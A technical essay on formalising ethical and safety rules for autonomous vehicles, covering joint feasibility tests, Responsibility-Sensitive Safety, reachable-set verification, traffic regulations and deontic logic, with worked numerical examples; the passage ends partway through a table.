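Hooker and Kim end their 2018 paper by proposing an "ethical blocks world", named after the blocks world of early AI research. The original was a simulated table with a few blocks, where a planning program had every relevant fact. In the ethical version, every agent would have a precisely defined action plan, so a computer could carry out the whole ethical assessment. They did not build it, and for now they leave it to human programmers to find the most general form of each action plan and to judge what it is rational to believe.

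Producing the test propositions is easier to automate. Kim and colleagues call it "fairly straightforward", because the procedure is fully specified. A program copies the reasons and actions from the ego vehicle's rule and another agent's plan into the consistency formula. The utility principle is harder to automate, since its formula compares the action with every permitted alternative. Kim and colleagues leave the task of determining whether a proposition is true to machine learning and other empirical methods. In traffic, much of the answer comes from mechanics, because whether two actions are physically possible together depends on the road users' positions and speeds and on how hard they can brake or turn.

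*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) models traffic in something close to a blocks world, without the ethics. Simulated cars drive on a grid, and at each step every car selects an intended action that nearby cars can access. Two intended actions conflict if the cars would cover the same grid point, or if the car behind would no longer have room to brake to a stop. Cai and colleagues prove that the cars never collide if all of them follow the protocol, and that all of them keep making progress when traffic is sparse. Real roads differ from this model because positions are continuous and road users don't announce their plans.

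### Joint feasibility

Agents' plans are jointly feasible if there are physically possible trajectories on which all the agents carry out their plans without colliding. The 2023 paper *Layered controller synthesis for dynamic multi-agent systems* defines a version of this problem for cars on a road network. The inputs are the cars' initial positions, limits on their speed, acceleration and deceleration, and a safety distance. A solution gives every car a trajectory that stays within those limits and keeps cars on the same stretch of road at least the safety distance apart. Further conditions cover neighbouring stretches.

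To connect this with action plans, let $x_i$ be the present state of agent $i$. Let $G_i(x_i)$ be the set of trajectories that start from that state, stay within the agent's dynamic limits and carry out its plan. If a pedestrian plans to cross the road, $G_i$ contains the various walks that would take her to the other side. Let $O_i(\tau_i,t)$ be the patch of road that agent $i$ covers at time $t$ when it follows trajectory $\tau_i$. With the ego vehicle as agent 0 and $n$ other road users, the plans are jointly feasible over the next $H$ seconds when

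$$\exists\,\tau_0\in G_0(x_0),\dots,\tau_n\in G_n(x_n):\quad O_i(\tau_i,t)\cap O_j(\tau_j,t)=\varnothing\quad\text{for all } i\ne j,\; 0\le t\le H$$

The ego vehicle's plan fails the joint test if this condition is false but the same condition for agents 1 to $n$ alone is true.

The logical formula also let a plan pass if the agents' reasons could never apply together. That exemption rarely applies to a moving car. If the car has a reason to drive on while a pedestrian is already crossing for reasons of her own, both sets of reasons apply now, so they can apply together. The test then comes down to a search for trajectories.

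### The braking case with numbers

Kim and colleagues gave no speeds or distances for the pedestrian who dashes out in front of a closely followed car. Suppose the ego vehicle and its follower both travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle takes 0.3 seconds to react. The pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead and walks at 1.5 m/s. The ego vehicle will cover the strip of road between 0.5 and 2.5 metres from the kerb. If we treat the pedestrian as a point, she is in that strip from 0.33 to 1.67 seconds after stepping out.

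If the ego vehicle does not brake, it reaches her line after 1.33 seconds, when she is 2 metres from the kerb, and hits her. If it brakes as hard as it can, it stops after

$$15\times 0.3+\frac{15^2}{2\times 8}=4.5+14.1=18.6\text{ metres}$$

which is 1.4 metres short of her.

The follower is 12 metres behind. Both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, so the follower needs more distance to stop only because its driver takes time to react. If the driver starts braking $T$ seconds after the ego vehicle does, the follower needs an extra $15T$ metres. It therefore collides only if $T$ is longer than 0.8 seconds. A follower that reacted in 0.3 seconds, like the ego vehicle, would stop with 7.5 metres to spare. That response is physically possible, so braking passes the test, even if 99 drivers in 100 would need a full second and hit the ego vehicle at 25 km/h.

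The ego vehicle does not have to stop, because the pedestrian will have left the strip after 1.67 seconds. If it brakes at 5.4 m/s², it reaches her line just after she has cleared it and can drive on behind her. This gives the follower much more time, but it works only if she keeps walking.

| Ego vehicle's plan | If she keeps walking | If she stops in the car's path | Longest reaction time with which the follower avoids a crash |
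|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 15 m/s | Hits her at 15 m/s | Hits her at 15 m/s | No braking needed |
| Brake at 5.4 m/s² until she is clear, then hold speed | Passes just behind her | Hits her at about 7.6 m/s | 1.8 s |
| Brake at 8 m/s² to a stop | Stops 1.4 m short | Stops 1.4 m short | 0.8 s |

Both braking plans pass the test if the pedestrian plans to keep walking. Under Kim and colleagues' theory, the vehicle would then have to use the utility principle to choose between them, weighing the risk that she freezes against the risk that the driver behind reacts slowly.

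Sometimes neither braking nor driving on passes the autonomy test. If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead instead of 20, the car hits her at 54 km/h without braking and at 27 km/h with full braking. Both plans are incompatible with hers, so the test gives no reason to prefer the slower impact.

Uncertain measurements cause a different problem, because the published formula depends on what the agent can rationally believe. Suppose the sensors show only that the pedestrian is between 14 and 26 metres ahead. If she is 26 metres away, she will leave the strip before the car arrives, even if it does not brake. Driving on is therefore compatible with her plan in one state that fits the evidence, which is enough to satisfy the formula. Read literally, the formula is easier to satisfy with worse sensors. To avoid this, a designer would have to require joint feasibility in every state the measurements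 allow, which is stricter than what Kim and colleagues wrote.

### Three road users on a seven-metre road

In the braking case, checking the pedestrian and the follower separately was enough. Now suppose the ego vehicle plans to pass a cyclist on a road 7 metres wide while an oncoming car approaches. Including safety margins, the ego vehicle needs 2 metres of width, the cyclist, who is swerving around potholes, needs 2.5, and the oncoming car needs 3.

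Any two of the three road users fit side by side. The ego vehicle and the cyclist need 4.5 metres, the ego vehicle and the oncoming car need 5, and the cyclist and the oncoming car need 5.5. All three together need 7.5 metres, which is half a metre wider than the road. A program that checks the ego vehicle against each of the others separately would accept a pass that brings all three abreast.

The separate checks go wrong because each can be passed with the ego vehicle in a different place. To clear the cyclist, the whole vehicle must be between 2.5 and 7 metres from the cyclist's kerb. To clear the oncoming car, it must be entirely within 4 metres of that kerb. Meeting both requirements leaves a gap of 1.5 metres, which is too narrow for the vehicle. The cyclist and the oncoming car can pass each other without difficulty, so their plans are compatible, and the ego vehicle's plan to pass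 at that moment fails the joint test.

Delaying the pass by two or three seconds is enough to fix this, because the ego vehicle can then meet the cyclist and the oncoming car one at a time. If both cars travel at 10 m/s and the cyclist at 5 m/s, the ego vehicle is alongside the bicycle for about 1.3 seconds and the oncoming car for about 0.4. The joint test therefore rules out particular trajectories but still allows overtaking.

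Research motivated by the growing civil use of drones also favours considering everyone together. In *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016) simulated a method that guarantees safety for three vehicles. It did significantly better on several measures than a method that extended pairwise avoidance to the whole group.

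Planning for one road user at a time can also make a solvable situation look impossible. In an example from *Joint-Space Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Learned Decentralized Heuristics* (2023), two robots have to swap places in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. One can wait in an alcove while the other goes by. A planner finds this solution if it considers both robots together, but if it settles the first robot's path before considering the second, the second is trapped. Two cars on a narrow lane with a passing place are in the same position, and a program that treats the oncoming car's predicted path as fixed may wrongly conclude that their plans conflict.

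### Some response or every response

Joint feasibility requires only that *some* combination of responses avoids a collision, so it lets the ego vehicle do almost anything that others are physically able to escape. The braking case assumed that the follower would react quickly and that the pedestrian would keep a fixed pace of 1.5 m/s. If she may change her pace too, she can clear the strip by accelerating at 0.6 m/s² to a slow jog. She still crosses the road, so the ego vehicle could continue at 54 km/h and pass the test.

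The opposite version requires that *every* allowed response by other road users avoid a collision. If "allowed" means physically possible, the follower might not brake at all, so both braking and driving on fail the test. A car could hardly enter traffic under this rule. The rule is usable only if it limits how badly others are assumed to behave, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and methods based on reachable sets do.

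Even with limits, a planner that guards against too many responses may stop moving, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the problem also includes milder excess caution, such as an automated vehicle creeping across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which performance was three times worse at crowd densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot froze outright only at a density of 0.55.

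Freezing may not protect other people's plans either. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) compares planners when a robot and a person approach each other head-on. With the most conservative planner, the robot froze almost immediately and the person had to do most of the avoiding. Similarly, a car that stops in a junction because it cannot rule out a collision blocks everyone who planned to drive through.

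*Frozone* (2020) recounts early work on the problem, which showed that even perfect prediction of pedestrians' paths would not help unless the planner also modelled cooperation, in which people and robots both adjust their paths. A workable rule must therefore let the ego vehicle count on some cooperation from others, and must specify how much.

Cai and colleagues use the "some response" test only to eliminate options. Before changing lane, a car checks whether the car behind could keep a safe stopping distance by braking as hard as possible. If it couldn't, the lane change is ruled out. Even if it could, the first car must send a request before moving over, and the protocol decides which of the conflicting cars has priority.

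UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible for the car, sets a limit between the two extremes. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a lane change must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second behind the car changing lanes. The calculation normally assumes the approaching vehicle starts braking 1.4 seconds after the lane change manoeuvre begins. This delay falls to 0.4 seconds if, for at least a second before the manoeuvre, the car changing lanes was already moving sideways and detected the full width of the approaching vehicle.

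For example, suppose the ego vehicle moves over at a steady 20 m/s while another car approaches in the target lane at 30 m/s. With the shorter delay, the rule requires an initial gap of

$$10\times 0.4+\frac{10^2}{2\times 3}+20\times 1=40.7\text{ metres}$$

With the longer delay, the gap is 50.7 metres. If the test required only that some response avoid a crash, and the other driver could brake at 8 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, a gap of just over 9 metres would be enough. If every response had to avoid a crash, including not braking, no gap would be large enough, because the faster car would eventually catch up.

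UN Regulation 157, for cars that drive themselves within a lane, varies the limit according to why the car is changing lanes. In the 2023 text from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees these rules, the car should aim not to slow an approaching vehicle at all, particularly when the lane change is not urgent. If traffic makes slowing the other vehicle necessary, the limit is again 3 m/s². It rises to 3.7 m/s² when the car is bringing itself to a safe stop after a problem, and the required gap falls to half a second when it moves towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. In the example above, with the 0.4-second delay, the initial gap would then be about 28 metres. The gap for each limit can be calculated from physics, but choosing 3 or 3.7 m/s² is a judgement about how much inconvenience one road user may impose on another.

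Newer rules rely less on such fixed limits. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UNECE forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts relied more on manufacturers' safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer may therefore have to choose and defend its own limit.

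### Working out what others plan to do

The calculation needs the set $G_i$ for every road user, but sensors measure positions and speeds, not plans. Regulation 157 requires the car to assess whether another vehicle may move into the car's lane, using cues such as that vehicle's indicator, its motion and the surrounding traffic. A prediction program makes similar inferences and produces one or more likely trajectories, which the planner treats as the other road user's intentions.

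A prediction of what someone will do can differ from what she plans to do. Suppose pedestrians at a crossing have learned that cars do not stop, so they wait. A program trained on recordings of the crossing predicts that the next pedestrian will wait. The car drives through, and the calculation finds no conflict with the predicted trajectory. Yet she planned to cross and waited only because the car would otherwise have hit her. To test for interference, the program would have to predict what she would do if the car gave way, and recordings in which cars never give way contain little evidence about that.

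Predicting each person's path separately causes a further error in the joint test. If two pedestrians are walking towards each other, a program that extends each path in a straight line will predict that they collide. The joint principle protects only sets of compatible plans, so the ego vehicle would not have to respect these two plans together, even though the pedestrians will easily avoid the collision. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) describes an alternative that predicts the trajectories of all interacting people together, using a model of collision avoidance learned from real pedestrians.

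Vehicles could also send one another their plans by radio. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of such systems, says that agreement between vehicles requires a way to detect conflicts, a way to assign roles or priority, a feasibility check and a fallback if agreement fails. Some planners describe their intended manoeuvres in ordinary language, but the survey notes that these still need checking against what the vehicle's controller can do. Radio messages would help little with pedestrians and cyclists, whose plans the car would still have to infer.

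### The cost of adding road users

Suppose there are six road users and the planner considers ten candidate trajectories for each. There are a million ways to choose one trajectory per road user. There are only 15 pairs of road users, with 100 combinations of trajectories each, so a program can check every pair of trajectories for collisions in 1,500 steps. It can reuse the results, because a set of six definite trajectories is free of collisions if no two of them collide. Finding six compatible trajectories takes the most computation, because in the worst case the program has to search much of the million combinations. A seventh road user raises the number of pairwise checks to 2,100 and the number of combinations to ten million.

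Methods that cover all possible movements require even more computation. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the states from which a vehicle can avoid a collision, usually on a grid of all the vehicles' combined states. If four numbers describe a car and each can take 50 values, one car has 6.25 million states and two cars together have about 39 trillion. Chen and colleagues describe using the method directly as impractical for more than two vehicles. They handled three vehicles by solving the problem for pairs and adding a program that chooses which conflicts each vehicle should avoid. *A Hybrid Framework for Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance* (2017) extends any method that works for $N$ vehicles to $N+1$.

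Researchers also save time by simplifying the problem. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (2016) turns collision avoidance at a junction into a scheduling problem. Planners can also assume that most road users will not react to the ego vehicle. In *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning*, adding four such agents raised the planning time only from about 67 to 71 milliseconds per step, which would fit within the tenth of a second available to a car's planner. However, the planner then no longer searches for joint solutions in which those people adjust their movements.

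Some newer methods search for good trajectories directly instead of filling in a grid. *Collisionless Multi-Agent Path Planning in the Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation* (2026) uses a desktop computer to solve an example in which 18 numbers describe the combined state, and recomputes the paths as the vehicles discover three obstacles. Such a search can confirm joint feasibility by finding one set of compatible trajectories. If it finds none, it may have missed one. The joint principle forbids a plan only when no compatible trajectories exist, so showing that a plan is permitted is much easier than showing that it is forbidden. A planner that runs out of time has shown neither, and its designer must decide in advance whether the car then goes or waits.

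## What a vehicle may assume about other road users

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot guarantee that it will avoid a crash, because any of the cars around it could swerve into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this case to argue that a self-driving car can promise only that it will never cause a crash. The value of that promise depends on what the car may assume about other road users. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), assumes limits on how hard they will brake and accelerate. Methods based on reachable sets allow for anything that traffic law permits other road users to do. Shared protocols assume the most, that every vehicle follows the same rules.

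### The five rules and the safe distance

The three authors, all at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted a guarantee that did not depend on test mileage. They estimate that developers would have to drive 30 billion miles to show a rate of one fatality per billion hours, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They turned instead to tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and reduced that duty to five rules:

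1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not move in front of another car without leaving it enough room.
3. Do not force your way through just because you have priority.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The third rule means, for example, that a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction.

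Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive a formula for the first rule from the worst case they think a following driver should prepare for. The front car, travelling at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking the model allows. The rear car, travelling at $v_r$, accelerates at $a$ for $\rho$ seconds before responding, then brakes at $b_r$, the gentlest braking the model allows.

While it is responding, the rear car covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r+a\rho$. It then needs $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_r$ to stop, while the front car needs $v_f^2/2b_f$. Because the rear car brakes no harder than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. The rear car therefore avoids a collision if the initial gap is more than

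$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 metres before it brakes and is then travelling at 16 m/s. The front car stops in 14.1 metres. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 32 metres, so the required gap is

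$$7.75+32-14.06=25.7\text{ metres}$$

If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs only another 16 metres and the required gap is 9.7 metres. The follower in the earlier braking case, 12 metres behind at the same speed, would therefore be at a safe distance under the second assumption but much too close under the first.

### The proper response and the assignment of blame

A safe gap prevents a crash only if the rear car reacts when the gap becomes too short. In RSS, this required reaction is the proper response. For the first $\rho$ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than $a$. It must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than $b_f$.

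Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car following these instructions never hits the car in front, provided the front car respects its braking limit and does not reverse. The gap is safe when the rear car first sets off. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response leads without a collision to either a safe gap or a standstill, so the next stretch of driving also begins safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the model's safety along the lane in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.

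Cars collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance, and treats a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car following another in the same lane is already close to it sideways, so when the gap gets too short, the rear car has to brake. Two cars travelling side by side are already close lengthwise, so when one drifts too close to the other, it has to stop drifting.

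Under RSS, any car that does not make its proper response is to blame for a collision. If a car cuts in 5 metres ahead of another, the sideways distance between them becomes unsafe after the distance along the road already has. The car that stayed in its lane had no sideways movement to correct, so the car that cut in is responsible. If the car changes lanes 30 metres ahead instead and the follower later fails to brake, the follower is responsible. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder.

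RSS checks other road users one at a time, the same method that wrongly allowed a three-abreast pass on the seven-metre road. It avoids that error because each check limits the car's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all the others. This works only because the duties in RSS were chosen so that they never conflict. If RSS also required a front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, the front car might have to accelerate and brake at once. The guarantee covers only collisions. As Cai and colleagues point out, RSS does not guarantee that anyone makes progress, and a road full of stationary cars satisfies it.

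### What each number costs, and whom

The formula follows from mechanics, but somebody has to choose its four parameters. The table starts from the 9.7-metre gap and changes one assumption at a time, with both cars at 15 m/s.

| Changed assumption | Required gap | Example of behaviour that no longer attracts blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 m | |
| Rear car may take 1 s to respond, up from 0.5 s | 20.0 m | Rear car starts braking after 0.8 s |
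| Rear car may accelerate at 4 m/s² while responding, up from 2 m/s² | 12.0 m | Rear car speeds up at 3 m/s² before braking |
| Rear car may brake at only 4 m/s², down from 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | Rear car brakes at 5 m/s² |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s², up from 8 m/s² | 12.5 m | Front car brakes at 9 m/s² |

A rear driver who is allowed to respond slowly or brake gently must keep a longer gap in exchange for that freedom. The rear driver must also keep a longer gap if the front car is allowed to brake harder, even though the front driver gains that freedom.

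Suppose the front car's limit stays at 8 m/s², the rear car follows at 9.7 metres, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² because a child has run into the road. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at 24 km/h despite complying with RSS. Under RSS, the front car is responsible, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car should never brake harder than the limit. Leaving out reaction time, a car at 15 m/s stops in 11.3 metres at 10 m/s² and in 14.1 metres at 8 m/s², so the limit, read literally, forbids the braking that would save a child 13 metres ahead.

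A regulator could raise the limit, but every following car would have to leave more room. With no limit, the formula treats each car ahead as stationary, and even the rear car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 23.8 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would prevent normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what each driver may expect of the others. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper that applies RSS to preventive braking in human-driven cars, also presents the model as an interpretation of human caution. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in deontic logic, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one.

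Lane changes show how much the choice matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, which they consider over-cautious, but UN Regulation 157 sets roughly that aim for non-urgent lane changes. In the earlier lane-change example, Regulation 171 required a gap of 40.7 or 50.7 metres. With the other parameters unchanged, RSS requires 50.3 metres if the approaching car can brake at 8 m/s² and 110 metres if it can brake at only 4 m/s².

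What a vehicle may assume about a pedestrian depends mainly on who has priority. RSS gives a standing pedestrian a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 m/s², so she could move half a metre before stopping. Suppose she stands at the kerb 10 metres ahead, within half a metre of the car's path. On a residential street she has priority, and the car must be able to stop before it reaches the space she could move into. With the parameters above and braking of 8 m/s², it may travel at no more than 29 km/h. At a crossing where she has a red light, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement and can pass at 54 km/h. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. The two cases differ only in the priority rule, since the distances and the likely injuries are the same.

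### Reachable sets and fail-safe manoeuvres

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich start from the law instead of a short list of braking and acceleration limits. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, define a car as legally safe if it never causes an accident while other road users do anything the traffic rules allow. Their program is a safety layer that checks the trajectories of an existing planner. The procedure, which repeats throughout the drive, has four steps:

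1. Calculate each road user's reachable set, which contains all the positions it could occupy at each future moment by steering, accelerating and braking legally.
2. Take the planner's intended trajectory and attach a fail-safe manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state, such as a stop in a safe area.
3. Check that the car, including during the fail-safe manoeuvre, never enters a region that another road user could occupy at the same moment.
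4. If the check succeeds, drive the first part of the trajectory. If it fails and no other trajectory passes, carry out the fail-safe manoeuvre verified in the previous cycle.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) sets out the inductive argument behind the last step. A car that starts with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre replaces it only after verifying another, so it always has one available. This manoeuvre must avoid a collision whatever legal responses other road users choose, whereas joint feasibility required only that some set of responses avoid one.

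Exact reachable sets are hard to compute. The researchers told the magazine Tech Briefs that they instead use simplified models of motion that are guaranteed to include everything a real road user can do. The simplified sets may also include positions that nobody could reach, which makes the car more cautious than necessary but does not cause it to miss a danger.

The sets also grow quickly with time. Suppose another car is travelling at 15 m/s and may accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s². After $t$ seconds, its centre could be anywhere on a stretch of road $4t^2$ metres long. If the ego vehicle is also travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² in its fail-safe manoeuvre, it stops in 1.9 seconds, by which time the stretch is 14 metres long. If it brakes at a gentler 4 m/s², it stops in 3.75 seconds and the stretch is 56 metres long. Planning for gentler braking therefore rules out many more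 trajectories. *Tackling Occlusions* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between keeping the passenger comfortable and avoiding excessive caution.

Pek and colleagues tested the safety layer on critical situations recorded in real urban traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when the planner supplying them ignored all other road users, which is good evidence that the layer blocks unsafe plans. Co-author Matthias Althoff told Tech Briefs that the layer caused no loss of driving performance in the simulations. Recorded traffic is weaker evidence about performance, because recorded drivers cannot become impatient with a hesitant car or exploit its caution.

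In a later article, Pek writes that existing online verification was also too slow for planners that recompute their trajectories at least 20 times a second, and that many methods offered no alternative when a plan failed the check. Other researchers have since built fail-safe trajectories into different kinds of planner. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component responsible for a behaviour must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets to driving decisions made by a large language model. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to discard options that would break traffic rules, but relies on the full reachable sets for safety.

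### When every vehicle follows the same protocol

Cai and colleagues' simulated cars can assume more about one another because they all run the same protocol. Every car must always have a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. The safety proof is inductive, like the others. If every car's backup plan is safe at the start of a time step, the protocol gives each car an action that causes no collision and leaves every backup plan safe at the next step.

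The protocol also determines who yields, which the joint autonomy test left open. Among cars travelling in the same direction on a road, those ahead choose before those behind. If a car's intended lane change conflicts with another car's action, the car with more tokens goes first, and identity numbers break ties. A car gains a token at each step in which it makes no forward progress and loses all its tokens when it moves forward, so a car that keeps yielding eventually gets priority. Waiting time is a reasonable basis for taking turns, but using it is a choice about fairness, since a full bus gains tokens no faster than a car with one occupant.

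The guarantee of progress assumes sparse traffic because cars on a grid of streets can otherwise fill a loop in which each waits for the one ahead. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues require the number of cars in the whole network to be at least two fewer than the number of grid points, excluding junctions, in its smallest loop. If that loop has 20 such points, the proof covers up to 18 cars. They also simulated denser traffic 100 times on each of three maps and saw no collisions or deadlocks. Between 36 and 77 per cent of the cars had arrived by the end, depending on the map, though new cars kept entering throughout.

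A single car that breaks the rules can invalidate the safety proof. If it forces its way into a gap that is too short, the car behind no longer has a safe backup plan, although it has followed every rule. The next step of the induction depends on that plan. A car that misreports its tokens can win every dispute and keep others waiting indefinitely, but it causes no collision if it obeys the remaining rules. The published protocol also assumes perfect information and error-free communication, and leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. The RSS guarantee against hitting the car in front still holds in more cases where other cars break the rules, since it depends on only two cars.

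### Hidden road users and lawbreakers

A building at a junction may hide a car travelling at any speed. If the ego vehicle had to prepare for every possibility, it could never pull out. The same problem arises on a motorway, where the car in front might hide a stationary one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay 45 metres back to guard against this, which is further than many drivers keep.

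RSS excludes situations it defines as unreasonable. The ego vehicle may assume that a hidden road user is not exceeding a speed chosen for that place, and that hidden traffic is not in a position it could have reached only by breaking the rules. In return, the ego vehicle must not drive unreasonably fast where others cannot see it.

The second assumption can lead to a crash for which nobody is clearly responsible. Suppose the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, and the ego vehicle, with no room to swerve, hits the stationary car. The ego vehicle was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from anything ahead of it. The driver who swerved broke that rule but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether anyone can blame that driver. They prove that no such crash happens if all road users comply,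 but this guarantee does not protect the person in the stationary car if one of them does not.

Koschi and Althoff (2020) deal with hidden traffic by adding phantom vehicles to the parts of the road the sensors cannot see and calculating the positions those vehicles could reach. They tested the method on the road in a BMW 7 series. The method still has to assume a maximum speed for the phantom vehicles. If the ego vehicle takes four seconds to turn left across the opposite lane, and a bend hides everything more than 60 metres away, a phantom car travelling at the 50 km/h limit covers 56 metres in that time, so the turn passes the check. But a real car travelling at 72 km/h would arrive after three seconds and have to brake hard.

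According to the press summary on the science news site Scimex, the Munich method works only if human drivers drive legally. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) reports the argument that a car verified against law-abiding traffic carries no liability. That argument answers the question of blame, but it does not protect passengers from being injured by a speeding driver.

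RSS adds a duty to compensate for other drivers' mistakes. If another car fails to make its proper response, the ego vehicle must take evasive action when it can do so without neglecting its duties to anyone else. It plans the evasion by assuming the other car will continue its present behaviour, which may not hold for someone who is already driving badly. A planner that uses reachable sets could similarly enlarge the set for any driver it sees breaking a rule. Enlarging it for everyone in advance would bring back the excessive caution that the legal limits were meant to prevent.

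Planners can avoid some of this caution by postponing decisions. Zheng and colleagues describe methods that plan one branch in case another car cuts in and a second in case it does not. Both branches begin with the same movement, so the ego vehicle can keep going until it is clear which branch applies. This makes better use of the designer's assumptions, but the designer still has to decide which behaviours to plan branches for.

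### The IEEE standard on reasonable assumptions

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on these choices, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard lists a minimum set of bounded assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in particular scenarios, which developers must consider when they build safety models such as RSS. It also describes ways to check whether a model takes these assumptions into account. It does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

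Reasonably foreseeable behaviour differs from legal behaviour. Many drivers exceed the speed limit, so a designer can foresee a car approaching the left turn at 72 km/h even though the law forbids it. Conversely, an emergency stop on an empty motorway may be legal in some circumstances, but a following driver does not expect it. A car can therefore pass a check against all legal behaviour by other road users and still ignore a common danger such as speeding.

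Developers also need numbers for the assumptions. IEEE 3321, a companion document published in April 2025, explains how to decide which assumptions apply as a situation develops and how to identify and validate values or ranges for them. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, covers additional scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) reported in May that an approved draft of the amendment was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer.

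The working group then had eight voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators occasionally attended as observers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulators to set the values, but the votes belonged to companies with a commercial interest in automated driving. No organisation representing pedestrians or cyclists had a vote.

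## Writing obligations in deontic and temporal logic

Deontic logic has operators for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. It can express "the car ought to yield", which stays true even if the car drives on, so driving on counts as a breach. "The car will yield" is a prediction, and would be false in that case. A program needs a language for obligations to work out what a car ought to do, including after the car has broken a rule.

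### Why "will" and "ought" need different logics

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) distinguishes four statements about a car: that it *will* change lanes, perhaps because it skids on a slippery patch; that it *can* change lanes; that it *sees to it that* it changes lanes, meaning the change is its own doing; and that it *ought to* change lanes. Most formal verification of automated vehicles uses temporal logic, which has no operators for the last two.

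The operator $\Box$, read here as "necessarily" (not "must rationally believe", as it was for Hooker and Kim), cannot express "ought", because whatever is necessarily true is true, so $\Box p$ implies $p$. If a developer wrote "the car ought to stay in its lane" as $\Box\,\text{stay}$, it would follow that the car stays in its lane, and every other obligation written this way would also be fulfilled. If the car left its lane, the specification would contain a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, so the car would have a duty to return to its lane and an equally valid duty to speed up.

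### Obligation as what the best choices guarantee

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a logic that the philosopher John Horty published in 2001. It represents the future as a tree in which each complete path is a history. At each moment, an agent has several choices. Each choice rules out some histories but leaves others open, because other agents and chance also affect what happens. The agent sees to it that $A$ if $A$ is true in every history its choice leaves open.

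Every history also has a numerical value, which all the agents share. One choice dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other agents do. (It may tie in some cases, as long as it is never worse.) The optimal choices are those that no other choice dominates. With the notation simplified, agent $\alpha$ ought to see to it that $A$ at moment $m$ when

$$K\subseteq |A|_m\quad\text{for every optimal choice } K$$

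where $|A|_m$ is the set of histories through $m$ in which $A$ is true. In words, an agent's obligations are whatever all its optimal choices guarantee.

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to join a road on which an approaching car has priority. The ego vehicle can wait or go, and the other car can keep its speed or brake. A designer gives the four histories these values:

| | Other car keeps its speed | Other car brakes |
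|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle waits | 8 | 6 |
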